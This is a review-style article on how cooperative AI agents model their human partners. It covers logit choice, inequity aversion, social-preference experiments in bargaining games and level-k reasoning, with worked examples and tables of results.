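# Theory-Based and Learned Models of Human Partners for Cooperative AI Agents

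## What an agent does with a model of its human partner

Research on human-AI cooperation studies AI agents that share a task with a person. The agent may be a robot arm that a person partly steers, a car merging in front of a human driver, or a program playing one of two cooks in a video game. In each case the agent chooses only its own actions, and whether they turn out well depends on what the person does next, so the agent needs to predict what the person will do. Any rule that produces such a prediction is a *human model*.

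Some researchers base their human models on behavioural economics, the study of how people actually make choices. They describe a person with a few parameters, such as how much the person dislikes unequal outcomes or how many steps ahead the person reasons. Others train a neural network to copy recorded behaviour, without a theory of why people act as they do. A third group combines human data with the assumption that people pursue a goal. Still others train the agent without a human model and hope that it copes with people anyway.

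A little vocabulary covers all of these. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The agent has a policy, and a human model is a policy too: a guess at the one the person follows. Write π_A for the agent's policy, π_H for the human model, and U(π_A, π_H) for the total reward the agent can expect when the two act together. The *best response* is then

BR(π_H) = the policy π_A that makes U(π_A, π_H) largest.

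"Best" here means best against the model. The formula does not include the actual person, which causes much of the subject's difficulty.

Games also differ in how far the players' interests agree. In a *common-payoff game* all players receive the same reward, as when two cooks share one score. In a *mixed-motive game* their interests partly agree and partly conflict. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) illustrates the difference with football. Teammates who care only about winning share one goal, but if each player gets a bonus for every goal he scores, the match has mixed motives, because each player also wants to be the one who shoots. In games of pure conflict, one side's gain is the other's loss. Chess, Go and two-player poker, where AI had many of its celebrated successes, are all of this kind, but such games are rare. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points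 to a standard catalogue of 144 two-player games with two actions each, in which the overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

### Why a wrong prediction costs more between teammates

Methods that worked for chess do not carry over directly to cooperation with humans. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) used two small games to explain why in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In both games, the agent chooses left or right, then the human chooses left or right. The agent assumes that the human will play perfectly.

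The first game is competitive, so the human tries to minimize the agent's reward. The agent calculates that if it goes right, a perfect opponent will go left, leaving it with 3, and that it would get less by going left. So it goes right. The human mistakenly goes right too, and the agent gets 7.

In the second game, both players receive the same reward. The agent goes left because both get 8 if the human then goes right. The human makes a mistake here too and goes left, so both get 1, the worst outcome in the game.

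In both cases, the agent wrongly assumed that the other player would play perfectly. This assumption is safe against an opponent, because perfect play is the worst case and an opponent's mistakes leave the agent no worse off than it planned for. It is risky with a teammate, since the agent is then planning for the best case and any mistake the teammate makes can only lower the result.

An old theorem shows that in a two-player game of pure conflict, a policy that does as well as possible against the worst opponent guarantees a minimum expected reward against every opponent. An agent can approach such a policy through *self-play*, training with copies of itself, without ever encountering a human. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), a study of a seven-player board game about alliances, states that once a game involves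 cooperation, self-play no longer guarantees good performance with humans, even with infinite computing power. Such a game may have endlessly many workable conventions, and people use only a few of them.

MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, give the example of a game in which two players each choose *a* or *b*, and both receive 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If one agent learns in self-play to choose *a* and another, trained separately, learns to choose *b*, each scores 1 with copies of itself, but they score 0 together. Flipping a coin is a safe policy because its expected reward is one half whatever the partner does, but two players who understand each other get 1 every time.

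But a competing agent gives up the cautious policy's guarantee as soon as it tries to profit from a particular opponent's habits. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) trained a poker agent to exploit such habits in a six-card version of the game. Against a wildly aggressive player, the agent won 0.82 big blinds (the unit of stakes) more per hand than the cautious policy did on the same deals, but it earned 0.17 less against a player who called a little too often. However, *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) argues that a best response to a slightly wrong model does only slightly worse, so the danger is a badly wrong model. A poker agent that distrusts its model can also return to the cautious policy and give up little, whereas a cooperating agent in the same position may have nothing better than a coin flip.

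### From a form to a working partner

All approaches that use a human model have the same four stages, and something can go wrong at each. Researchers choose a form for the model, fit it to data or set its parameters by assumption, compute a best response to it, and then pair the agent with real people.

Choosing a form means deciding in advance which kinds of behaviour the model can express at all. The most widely used building block is *logit choice*, also called Boltzmann rationality: people choose better actions more often, but not always. In the version that the roboticist Dragan, in *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction*, presents, the probability that a person in situation s takes action a is

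P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β · Q(s, b)),

where Q(s, a) is how good the action is by the person's own lights, the sum runs over all actions b open to the person, and β sets how reliably the person picks the better one. With only two actions, A and B, this becomes

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (Q(A) − Q(B)))).

The cooperative game above shows the effect of β. Once the agent has gone left, the human chooses between payoffs of 8 and 1. With β = 0, the human picks at random, and going left is worth 4.5 on average. With β = 0.1, the human chooses the 8 about 67 per cent of the time, and going left is worth about 5.7. With β = 1, the human almost always chooses the 8, and going left is worth about 7.99. The agent in effect assumed an infinite β. If it had assumed β = 0.1, it would have compared 5.7 with the value of going right, and might have chosen differently.

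At this stage, there is a risk that no parameter setting describes the person. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) describes a system in which a human and a robot act together on the same controls, and it models each of them by levels of reasoning about the other. The learning procedure builds five levels for each, because earlier work suggested that five can be enough to describe human strategic behaviour. If the person is distracted or pursuing a different goal, such a system can still only choose the closest level, even if it fits poorly. As a partial safeguard, Dragan suggests estimating β along with the person's goals instead of setting it by hand. A very low estimate is then a warning that someone who seems irrational under the model may be acting sensibly for reasons the model leaves out.

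Fitting means adjusting the model until it gives high probability to what people did. The usual yardstick is *cross-entropy*. For N recorded actions it is

−(1/N) · Σ log q(aᵢ | sᵢ),

where q(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the action the person really took. An action that the model gave probability 0.8 adds 0.22 to the sum; one that it gave probability 0.1 adds 2.30. Lower is better, and confident mistakes cost the most. The same measure serves to train a network on human actions (*behaviour cloning*) and to test any finished model on people it has not met.

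An agent may have too little data about its partner, and different people can also make identical choices. In the logit formula, only the product of β and the difference in value matters, so choices alone cannot distinguish a careful person who cares mildly from a careless person who cares a great deal. The two could behave differently once the stakes change.

Low cross-entropy does not guarantee a good partner either, because a model's error affects the reward only if it changes the agent's decision. If the human in the earlier matching game plays *a* 60 per cent of the time, a model that predicts 45 per cent is much closer than one that predicts 95 per cent, and has lower cross-entropy (0.72 against 1.23). Yet an agent that best responds to the closer model plays *b* and matches 40 per cent of the time, while an agent that best responds to the other plays *a* and matches 60 per cent of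 the time.

To compute the best response, researchers usually put the human model inside the simulated environment, so that the partner's moves are part of the environment's behavior, and then run ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from reward. Garrido-Merchán (2026) shows in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that this method is exact if the partner's policy stays fixed but fails if the partner is also learning. Many researchers freeze the partner on purpose. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) explain in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* that two agents that learn together tend to settle on a private convention that a newcomer does not share. Freezing one of them prevents this, but it treats the person as someone who never learns.

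Optimisation also makes the model's mistakes matter more, because reinforcement learning searches for anything that earns reward against the model, including reward that exists only because the model is wrong. If a cloned partner always steps aside in a corridor because nobody in the recordings refused to, the agent will learn to barge through. Carroll and colleagues point out this weakness in their own cloned models.

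Once the agent starts working with people, it uses the model in situations that differ from those on which researchers fitted it, a problem called *distribution shift*. Some of the shift is due to chance, but the agent also causes some of it, because its new way of acting leads the pair into situations that no one recorded. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), by Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), cites a result that a model with error rate ε on test data can accumulate errors of order εT² over T steps of interaction, so doubling the length of the task can quadruple the total. Errors compound this way because a wrong prediction takes the agent into an unfamiliar situation, where its next prediction is more likely to be wrong too.

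People also behave differently with different partners. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (2026) tested which of six types of model best matched each player's timing in a card game where players had to judge how long to wait before playing. People appeared to wait a constant time with simple partners, such as one that acted at random, but models that revise their beliefs as evidence comes in fitted best when the partners were more complex. A model fitted to a person with one partner may therefore need more than new settings when the partner changes, because the type of model that fits best can change too.

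### How much each approach assumes

The approaches can be ordered roughly by how much they assume about people. A theory with a few fitted parameters assumes the most, followed by the combined approaches, then a network that copies behaviour, and finally approaches with no human model at all. Swamy and colleagues compared some of these approaches in a simulated driving task. They call the theory-guided kind "grey box" and the copying kind "black box".

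Dragan pictures the trade-off as a map of all possible policies, with human behaviour in one small region. A theory covers only a small area, on the assumption that human behaviour lies within it. A little data is then enough to find that behaviour, but no amount of data will help if the assumption is wrong. A flexible network covers far more of the map, probably including human behaviour, but locating that behaviour takes many recordings, which provide little information about situations that nobody recorded.

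Agents trained without an explicit human model still make assumptions about their partners. Carroll and colleagues observe that an agent trained in self-play treats its partner as a copy of itself, which amounts to a poor human model. Fictitious Co-Play, which Simmons and colleagues use as a baseline, loosens this assumption by training the agent with many partners saved at different stages of their own self-play, from clumsy to expert. It needs no human data, but its clumsy partners make the mistakes of half-trained networks rather than those of people. Simmons and colleagues instead give their simulated partners human limits taken from physiology, including a delay of roughly 140 to 190 milliseconds between seeing and acting, and otherwise let them pursue the same reward as everyone else. This is also a theory-based model, but its theory covers perception and movement, not motives.

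The practical value of a partner model depends on four things, and one approach need not be best on all of them. The first is how much the agent and a real person achieve together. The second is whether the model still works in a new situation, such as a changed task or an unfamiliar partner. The third is whether people can inspect the model and spot a false assumption about human behaviour before the agent acts on it. The fourth is what happens to the model when people get used to the agent and start to behave differently because of it.

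## Modelling what the partner wants with inequity aversion

Under logit choice, people mostly pick the action they value more, but a designer has to specify what they value. When two people bargain, each person's own money or points is often the wrong measure, though it is the easiest to specify.

Economists study inequity aversion with the *ultimatum game*, in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, both get nothing. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) collected results from several countries. Roughly 60 to 80 per cent of offers gave the responder between 40 and 50 per cent of the money, only about 3 per cent gave her less than 20 per cent, and responders often rejected the low offers. The pattern held in Indonesia even when the sum equalled three months of the players' income.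 If players cared only about money, responders would accept any positive offer, and proposers who expected this would offer next to nothing.

Fehr and Schmidt's explanation is *inequity aversion*, a dislike of receiving less than others and, usually more weakly, of receiving more. If player i receives x_i and player j receives x_j, then player i's utility is

U_i = x_i − α · max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β · max(x_i − x_j, 0).

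The first penalty applies when i is behind, the second when i is ahead. (This β is unrelated to the β of logit choice, so λ stands for the logit parameter where both appear.) A person who is ahead and has β = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player, because giving it away closes the gap by two dollars. A person who is behind and has α = 4 would give up a dollar to cost the other player $1.25. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α and lies between 0 and 1. They believe that some people enjoy being ahead, which would make β negative, but they leave these people out because they barely affect the outcomes of the experiments they analyze.

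In a common-payoff game, x_i always equals x_j, so both penalties are zero and the model reduces to self-interest. Inequity aversion can therefore improve a cooperative agent's predictions only where one partner can end up with more than the other, as in bargaining, sharing out work or dividing a resource.

### A ten-dollar negotiation

Suppose an agent has $10 to split and offers the responder s dollars. If she accepts an offer below $5, she gets 10 − 2s dollars less than the agent, so her utility is s − α(10 − 2s). If she rejects it, both get nothing and her utility is 0. With α = 1, her utility from accepting is 3s − 10, so she accepts offers of about $3.33 or more. In general, the smallest share she accepts is α/(1 + 2α), which stays below one half however large α is.

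Real responders are less exact, so the agent adds logit noise with λ = 1:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(3s − 10))).

| Offer | Responder's utility from accepting | Chance she accepts | Agent's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | −4 | 1.8% | $0.14 |
| $3 | −1 | 26.9% | $1.88 |
| $4 | 2 | 88.1% | $5.28 |
| $5 | 5 | 99.3% | $4.97 |

The best whole-dollar offer is $4. An agent that assumed the same responder was selfish (α = 0) but equally noisy would offer $2 and expect to earn $7.05, but it would earn 14 cents on average.

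An agent rarely knows its partner's α, but it can choose an offer using a guess about how α varies across the population. *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences* (Blanco, Engelmann and Normann, 2006) lists the values that Fehr and Schmidt assumed: 30 per cent of people have α = 0, 30 per cent have 0.5, 30 per cent have 1, and 10 per cent have 4. Ignoring noise, 60 per cent of responders accept an offer just above $2.50, which earns the agent about $4.50 on average. An offer just above $3.33 is accepted by 90 per cent and earns about $6.00 on average. Everyone accepts an offer just above $4.44, but the agent then keeps only about $5.56. The agent therefore does best to offer about a third, even though 10 per cent of responders will refuse.

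The theory is appealing because it still makes predictions when the rules change. Suppose several responders compete for one offer, and chance picks among those who accept. No responder can prevent an unequal outcome by refusing, because somebody else will accept, so even a strongly inequity-averse person may as well take a bad offer. Fehr and Schmidt cite an experiment of this kind in which, by the fifth and last round, 71 per cent of responders would accept an offer of nothing. A rule of thumb learned from two-player games, such as "people refuse less than 30 per cent", would fail badly here. Fehr and Schmidt already knew about these market results when they published the model, so they did not forecast them.

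### An agent that learned the weights

Gal, Pfeffer and colleagues (2004), in *Learning Social Preferences in Games*, put a model of this family into an agent that negotiated with real people. They used the trading game Colored Trails, on a four-by-four board of coloured squares. To enter a square, a player must hand in a tile of the same colour. Each player starts at a random place with four random tiles. Reaching the goal square earns 100 points, each leftover tile earns 5, and a player who doesn't reach the goal loses 10 for each square still to go. One player, the allocator, may propose a swap of tiles. The other, the deliberator, can only accept or reject it. If the deliberator rejects it, both players keep the tiles they had. It is an ultimatum game with many possible deals and unequal starting positions.

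The model predicts whether a human deliberator will accept. It scores each proposal on four features:

- how many points the deliberator gains from the trade;
- how many points the two players gain together;
- how far ahead of the allocator the deliberator finishes;
- how much more the deliberator gains from the trade than the allocator does.

The deliberator's utility is a weighted sum of these features, and a logit formula turns it into a probability of acceptance. Unlike Fehr and Schmidt's penalties, the last two features are signed, so a positive weight means that the deliberator dislikes being behind and *likes* being ahead. This is therefore a social-preference model, but not strictly an inequity-aversion model.

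Gal and colleagues expected that a single set of weights would fit many people badly, while separate weights for each person would require many games with that person. They compromised by using a *mixture of types*, in which each type has its own weights and each deliberator has some probability of belonging to each type. The learning procedure alternates between estimating how likely each recorded response is under each type and adjusting each type's weights, relying most on the responses that probably came from that type.

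The training data were 192 games among 32 people. The fitted model had two types, with shares of 36 and 63 per cent. Both types put a high weight on joint gain. The smaller type also cared about who finished ahead, while the larger type also cared about who gained more from the trade. When Gal and colleagues allowed a third type, it received almost no probability.

They then tested the agent on 10 new people over 21 rounds. In each round, four allocators proposed swaps from identical starting positions, each to a different human deliberator. The first allocator was the agent with the learned model, and the second was a human. The third, the Nash equilibrium agent, assumed the deliberator was selfish and proposed the deal that was best for itself among those that left the deliberator no worse off. The fourth, the Nash bargaining agent, maximised the product of the two players' gains and made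 no offer when no deal helped both. The participants believed that all the players were human.

| Allocator | Total score | Accepted | Declined | No offer made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned social preferences | 2,880 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| Human proposers | 2,440 | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| Nash bargaining | 2,400 | 14 | 2 | 5 |
| Nash equilibrium | 2,100 | 13 | 8 | 0 |

The agent's lead over the Nash equilibrium player was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Its 18 per cent lead over the human proposers was significant only at the 10 per cent level and, with 21 rounds and ten people, is suggestive at best.

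Two rounds show how the learned model helped its agent earn points. In one, the allocator would have had 75 points without a deal and the deliberator 150. The Nash equilibrium agent proposed a trade that would have given them 180 and 155, and the deliberator, who would have gained only 5 points, refused. The agent using the learned model proposed 170 each, the same split the human allocator proposed, and the deliberator accepted. In the other round, the deliberator was ahead by 170 points to 45. The agent asked her to give up 20 points so that it could gain 25, and she agreed. The training data contained only one acceptance of this kind, yet the agent made such requests four times and people agreed every time. Fehr and Schmidt's formula also fits this case if the deliberator's β is above about 0.44.

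This model takes its form from theory and learns its weights from data. Its four features come from behavioural economics and refer only to scores, so the model can be applied to boards that were not in the data. Only nine numbers had to be learned (four weights for each type and the split between the types), which is why 192 games were enough. Good predictions do not prove that the weights describe people's real motives.

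### Fairness as a prediction and fairness as a motive

Gal and colleagues' agent chose the proposal that maximised its own expected score, without valuing fairness itself. It modelled the deliberator's social preferences because they affected what she would accept. Other researchers instead use the same formula as the agent's own reward.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, did this with groups of five artificial agents in two video games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back only if the agents leave enough of them unpicked. Agents can also fine one another. Each agent's reward was the apples it collected minus the two Fehr–Schmidt penalties, averaged over the other players. Because agents collect apples at different times,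 the penalties compared running totals in which older rewards count for less.

Ordinary reinforcement learners did badly as a group in both games. Aversion to earning more than others helped most in Cleanup, if enough agents had it, because free-riding then lowered an agent's reward immediately rather than much later. Aversion to earning less than others helped most in Harvest, where even one such agent in a group of five helped by fining greedy agents.

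These results concern cooperation among machines, though they are sometimes taken as support for inequity aversion as a model of humans. Hughes and colleagues searched for parameter values that made agents cooperate with one another, and the best they found were α = 5 and β = 0.05. Such values need not predict human behaviour. A responder with α = 5 would refuse any offer under about $4.55 out of $10, a far higher threshold than the average person's in experiments. Even an agent that predicts people well can use its predictions either to be generous to them or to exploit them.

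### Whether α and β follow a person from game to game

If α and β describe a person, an agent should be able to measure them in one situation and use them in another. Blanco and colleagues tested this in the later version of their study (2010). They had 72 students play four games for money and analysed the 61 whose choices gave clear estimates. They estimated α from the lowest ultimatum offer each student would accept. To estimate β, they repeatedly asked each student to choose either £20 for themselves and nothing for the other player, or £x each. Someone indifferent between the two options has β = 1 − x/20.

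These numbers imply predictions for other choices. In a prisoner's dilemma where the players move in turn, for example, a student whose partner has already cooperated can cooperate too, which gives them £14 each, or defect, which gives her £17 and her partner £7. Defecting is worth 17 − 10β to her, so she should defect if β is below 0.3. The study also included a public-good game, in which each pound a player contributed paid 70p to each player.

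| Prediction | Number it applies to | Number who did it in total | Of those it applies to | Of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β above 0.5: offers half in the ultimatum game | 33 | 29 | 18 of 33 | 11 of 26 |
| β below 0.3: contributes nothing to the public good | 20 | 17 | 7 of 20 | 10 of 41 |
| β below 0.3: defects after the partner cooperates | 20 | 38 | 16 of 20 | 22 of 41 |
| α below 0.52: cooperates when moving first | 30 | 21 | 10 of 30 | 11 of 31 |

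In three of the four rows, the model predicts roughly the right totals but the wrong people. For example, it predicted that 20 students would contribute nothing, and 17 did, but only seven of those 17 were among the predicted 20. In the third row, β helps to predict who will defect, but far more people defect than the model predicts. The prediction in the last row also assumes that players correctly guess what others are like, so wrong guesses might explain part of its failure.

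Noise probably doesn't fully explain this, even though each student made most of these decisions only once. Students who cooperated as second movers also tended to make higher ultimatum offers (a correlation of 0.49) and to contribute more to the public good (0.41). People were fairly consistent, but α and β missed much of that consistency. Blanco and colleagues suspect that the formula stands in for several motives, and that different motives matter in different games. They would therefore trust a fitted model only in games where the same motives dominate.

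The theory worked well at the group level. Fitting a single α and β to everyone gave 0.91 and 0.38, close to the averages Fehr and Schmidt had assumed. An agent that makes one offer to each of many strangers can therefore reasonably use the formula. There is much weaker support for measuring one user's α in a negotiation and then using it to predict how she will share chores.

The best reply is Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk's *The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (2018). They collected many choices from each of 174 Swiss students and fitted a richer model, with separate weights for being ahead, being behind, and having been treated kindly or unkindly. They found three types, which were stable over time. About 40 per cent of the students were strong altruists, who would pay 86 cents to give the other player a dollar when ahead and 19 cents when behind. About half were moderate altruists, who would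 pay 15 and 7 cents. The remaining tenth disliked being behind so much that they would pay 78 cents to take a dollar away from someone who had more.

Bruhin and colleagues then predicted what the same people would do in ten trust games and two games with rewards and punishments. Knowing a person's type improved the predictions substantially over demographic and personality data. It also worked almost as well as a separate model of each person, with 12 fitted parameters instead of 640. The predictions were clearly wrong in one case. Students who hated being behind should never have repaid another player's trust, but they did when it cost them fairly little. This is still better evidence for transfer between games than Blanco and colleagues found, probably because Bruhin and colleagues had more data per person and a model that includes reciprocity. It supports social-preference models in general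 more than the two-parameter version, since no type in this sample disliked both being ahead and being behind.

That absence is partly due to who took part in the studies. In their review *Social Preferences*, Fehr and Charness (2024) compare studies that sorted people by the same test. People who dislike inequality in both directions make up 7 to 12 per cent of the student samples but 23 to 68 per cent of the samples from the wider population. An agent fitted to data from students would badly underestimate how many of its users care about equality.

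The review also reports a meta-analysis of 297 estimates from 41 articles. In Fehr and Schmidt's notation, the averages are α = 0.53 and β = 0.33, but they depend on the kind of game. α averages 0.27 in games where one player divides the money and 0.73 in games where both players make strategic choices. In the ten-dollar negotiation, that difference raises the lowest acceptable offer from about $1.74 to $2.96. A designer therefore does better to take α from games that resemble the agent's task than from the overall average.

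### What payoff differences leave out

Other theories of social preference start from cases where people's behaviour changes even though the payoffs stay the same. Fehr and Charness describe an experiment in which a proposer can keep 8 and offer 2. When the proposer could have offered an even split instead, 44 per cent of responders reject the 2, but only 18 per cent do when the proposer had no alternative. Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts the same rejections in both cases, since anyone with α above one third should reject. The responders seem to be reacting to what the proposer meant by the offer.

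Theories of *reciprocity* build this in. In the economist Matthew Rabin's version, a player's utility is

U_i = x_i + ρ · (how kind i believes j is) · (how kind i is to j),

where ρ is the weight on reciprocity and unkindness counts as negative. Answering kindness with kindness makes the product positive, and so does answering spite with spite. A human model of this kind needs to represent what the person believes about the agent's intentions, which is much harder to estimate than a payoff gap.

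In another rival theory, people do not value equality for its own sake. Half of the participants in one experiment by Charness and Rabin chose 375 for themselves and 750 for the other player over 400 each. No inequity-averse person would choose this, because it costs her money and puts her behind. The choice makes sense if people also value the total payoff, which rises from 800 to 1,125. Defenders of inequity aversion responded to a similar finding by pointing out that the participants were economics and business students, and that people from other fields put more weight on equality.

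Merit matters too. People take more for themselves when they earned the money, and they give more to a partner who earned it. This objection is easier to accommodate, because the equal split in the formula can give way to whatever share the person regards as fair. If the two players have X to divide, F is i's fair share of it and i receives y, the utility becomes

U_i = y − α · max(F·X − y, 0) − β · max(y − F·X, 0).

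People disagree about F. In one experiment that Fehr and Charness discuss, 43.5 per cent of participants thought that everyone should get the same, 38.1 per cent wanted shares to follow what each player had invested, and 18.4 per cent thought that each player should keep what they had produced, including any part due to luck. An agent dividing the proceeds of joint work would have to estimate both its partner's idea of fairness and how strongly she holds it.

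Wording is the hardest problem for any theory based on payoffs. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reviews experiments that change the wording of a game while keeping the payoffs the same. Responders in the ultimatum game refuse more offers when the instructions describe refusal as rejecting the offer than when they describe it as reducing the proposer's earnings. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma depends on whether the experimenter calls it the community game or the Wall Street game. Adding an option can also change the choices of people who don't take it. When people could only give money to a stranger or keep it, about 70 per cent gave something. When they could also take a dollar from the stranger, only 20 per cent did so, but the most common choice became giving nothing. An agent that talks to its partner has to choose how to word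 each proposal, and a model based only on payoffs cannot help it choose.

Fehr and Schmidt agreed from the start that intentions matter, but left them out to keep their model usable, partly because Rabin's theory covered only games with two players who move at the same time. Later theories lifted that restriction, but Fehr and Charness note that reciprocity models still tend to allow several outcomes, some of them odd, even in very simple games. In the example above, Rabin's theory allows a proposer to offer 2 while knowing that the responder will refuse. Multiple outcomes are a practical problem for an agent, which needs one probability for each response.

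Bruhin and colleagues also measured how much a player's earlier kindness matters. When ahead, their average participant would pay 33 cents to give the other player a dollar, and at most 50 cents if that player had been kind first. Payoff differences mattered more than reciprocity for all three types. This is a fair reason to begin with the simple formula for an agent that makes a single offer to a stranger. In repeated negotiation, each side remembers how the other behaved last time, so a formula containing only the current payoffs will miss more of what people do.

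## Modelling how far the partner reasons with level-k

Two people who want the same outcome can still fail to reach it, because each has to guess what the other will do. Inequity aversion can't help an agent with this problem. *Level-k* models instead describe how many steps of reasoning about the other player a person takes before acting.

Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, give the standard definition. A level-0 player doesn't think about anyone else, and the modeller specifies her behaviour directly, often as a random choice. Every player above level 0 believes that the others are exactly one level lower and best responds to that belief:

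a_k = BR(a_(k−1)), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

where a_k is the action of a level-k player.

It is odd for a level-3 player to believe that everybody else is at level 2. In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (2004), Camerer, Ho and Chong let each player expect a mixture of all the levels below her own. In this *cognitive hierarchy*, the levels have Poisson shares,

f(k) = e^(−τ) · τ^k / k!,

where τ is the average level. Camerer and his co-authors found that a τ of about 1.5 fits many games. Levels 0, 1 and 2 then have shares of about 0.22, 0.33 and 0.25, and only about 7 per cent of people are above level 3. A level-2 player considers only levels 0 and 1, so she rescales their shares to add up to one and expects 40 per cent of the others to be at level 0 and 60 per cent at level 1.

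### From a guessing game to a stag hunt

In the guessing game, everyone in a large group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players guess at random, so their average is 50. A level-1 player therefore guesses 33, and a level-2 player guesses 22.

| Level | Guess under level-k | Guess under the cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5 | Share of players, τ = 1.5 |
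|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 on average | 50 on average | 22% |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33% |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 | 25% |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 | 13% |

Players who reason without limit all guess 0, the only guess that nobody would want to change if everyone made it. But an agent that guesses 0 against real people will usually lose. Under the cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5, the average guess is about 33.5, so the agent should guess about 22. In Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiments, first guesses averaged about 37, so the winning number was near 24.

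The best argument for describing a partner by depth of reasoning is that a level-k model assumes less than standard game theory and has very few parameters to estimate. Standard game theory assumes that each player predicts the others correctly, which is a strong assumption to make about strangers. A level-k model drops that assumption. It also needs only the payoffs and a rule for level 0, so an agent can apply it to a game that nobody has played before.

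The rule for level 0 matters a great deal in cooperation. In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose stag or hare. If both choose stag, each gets 4. A hunter who chooses stag alone gets 0, and one who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does.

If level 0 chooses at random, stag has an average payoff of 2 for a level-1 hunter, so she chooses hare. A level-2 hunter expects hare and chooses it too, as does every hunter above her. If level 0 instead chooses stag because it is the bigger prize, level 1 does best with stag, and so does every higher level. Stag is the better choice only if the other hunter picks it more than three quarters of the time, so raising level 0's chance of choosing stag from 70 to 80 per cent switches every higher level from hare to stag.

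An agent that wrongly expects hare gets 3 and its partner gets 0, and these payoffs are reversed if it wrongly expects stag. Either way, the pair earns 3 points in total when 8 were available. Measuring the partner's depth more carefully would not prevent either mistake, because every level above 0 makes the same choice. The prediction depends largely on how level 0 behaves, which the theory leaves to the designer. If two players only have to match each other's choice and level 0 chooses at random, level 1 is indifferent between the options, and the model predicts nothing until the designer decides which option stands out.

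Noise can change the prediction again. Suppose level 0 always hunts stag, while each higher level follows logit choice with λ = 1 and assumes its partner is one level below, allowing for any noise in that partner's choices. Level 1 then chooses stag 73 per cent of the time, level 2 48 per cent and level 3 25 per cent. Deeper reasoners cooperate less, although all levels have the same preferences, because each level expects a greater risk of hunting stag alone than the level below it does.

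An agent may also be unable to infer its partner's level from her actions. Zhang and Sarkar give the example of two people who each demand part of a pool of items and get nothing if their demands overlap. If there are ten items and a level-0 player demands seven, a level-1 player demands the remaining three, and a level-2 player responds by demanding seven. An agent that sees a demand for seven can't tell whether its partner is thinking two steps ahead or not at all, and the difference could matter in their next task.

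People seem to reason only a few levels deep, but the depth varies. *CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports that James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown found a maximum level of three to be enough to capture human play. *Modeling Deep Strategic Reasoning by Humans in Competitive Games* (Qu, Doshi and Goodie) notes that earlier studies mostly found people reasoning no more than one level deep, while newer evidence points to deeper reasoning when games are competitive and therefore simpler to think about. A designer who bases a partner model's depth on competitive experiments may therefore overestimate how far a teammate will reason.

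### Negotiators who think about a rival

In Gal and colleagues' negotiations, the person the agent modelled only had to accept or reject an offer. Ficici and Pfeffer (2008), in *Modeling how Humans Reason about Others with Partial Information*, studied people who had to think ahead, using a three-player version of the same trading game. Two proposers each offer a swap to one responder, who can accept at most one. The proposers know what the responder holds but not what the other proposer holds, so to make a good offer, each must guess about the other.

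Ficici and Pfeffer collected 268 games among 69 people and fitted models in which proposers reason to increasing depth. In the simplest model, the proposer considers only how much each offer would benefit the two sides. In the next, the proposer also considers whether the responder will accept. In the level-one model, the proposer also predicts the rival's offer for each set of tiles the rival might hold, and works out the chance that the responder will prefer the proposer's own offer. In the level-two model, the rival reasons about the proposer in the same way.

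On games held out from training, cross-entropy fell from 3.00 for the simplest model to 2.84 and then 2.75 for level one, against 3.73 for random guessing. Level two did no better than level one, and the computation required grows exponentially with each level. The gains are modest. A cross-entropy of 2.75 corresponds to giving the person's actual offer a probability of about 6 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent for random guessing.

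Ficici and Pfeffer then tested agents built from these models with 59 new people. *Emulators* made the offer that a human was most likely to make, according to the model. *Best-response agents* used the same models to predict the rival and then chose the offer with the highest expected gain for themselves. Each agent played the same 45 starting positions as a human proposer.

| Proposer | Model of human proposers | Offers accepted | Proposer's gain | Responder's gain |
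|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | none | 24.9 | 1,693 | 1,851 |
| Emulator | ignores the other players | 7.4 | 574 | 163 |
| Emulator | considers the responder | 19.8 | 1,325 | 1,418 |
| Emulator | considers responder and rival | 25.9 | 1,739 | 1,870 |
| Best response | ignores the other players | 14.0 | 1,427 | 527 |
| Best response | considers the responder | 15.2 | 1,575 | 572 |
| Best response | considers responder and rival | 15.2 | 1,531 | 498 |

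(Accepted offers are not whole numbers because Ficici and Pfeffer averaged the outcomes when several proposers made the same offer.)

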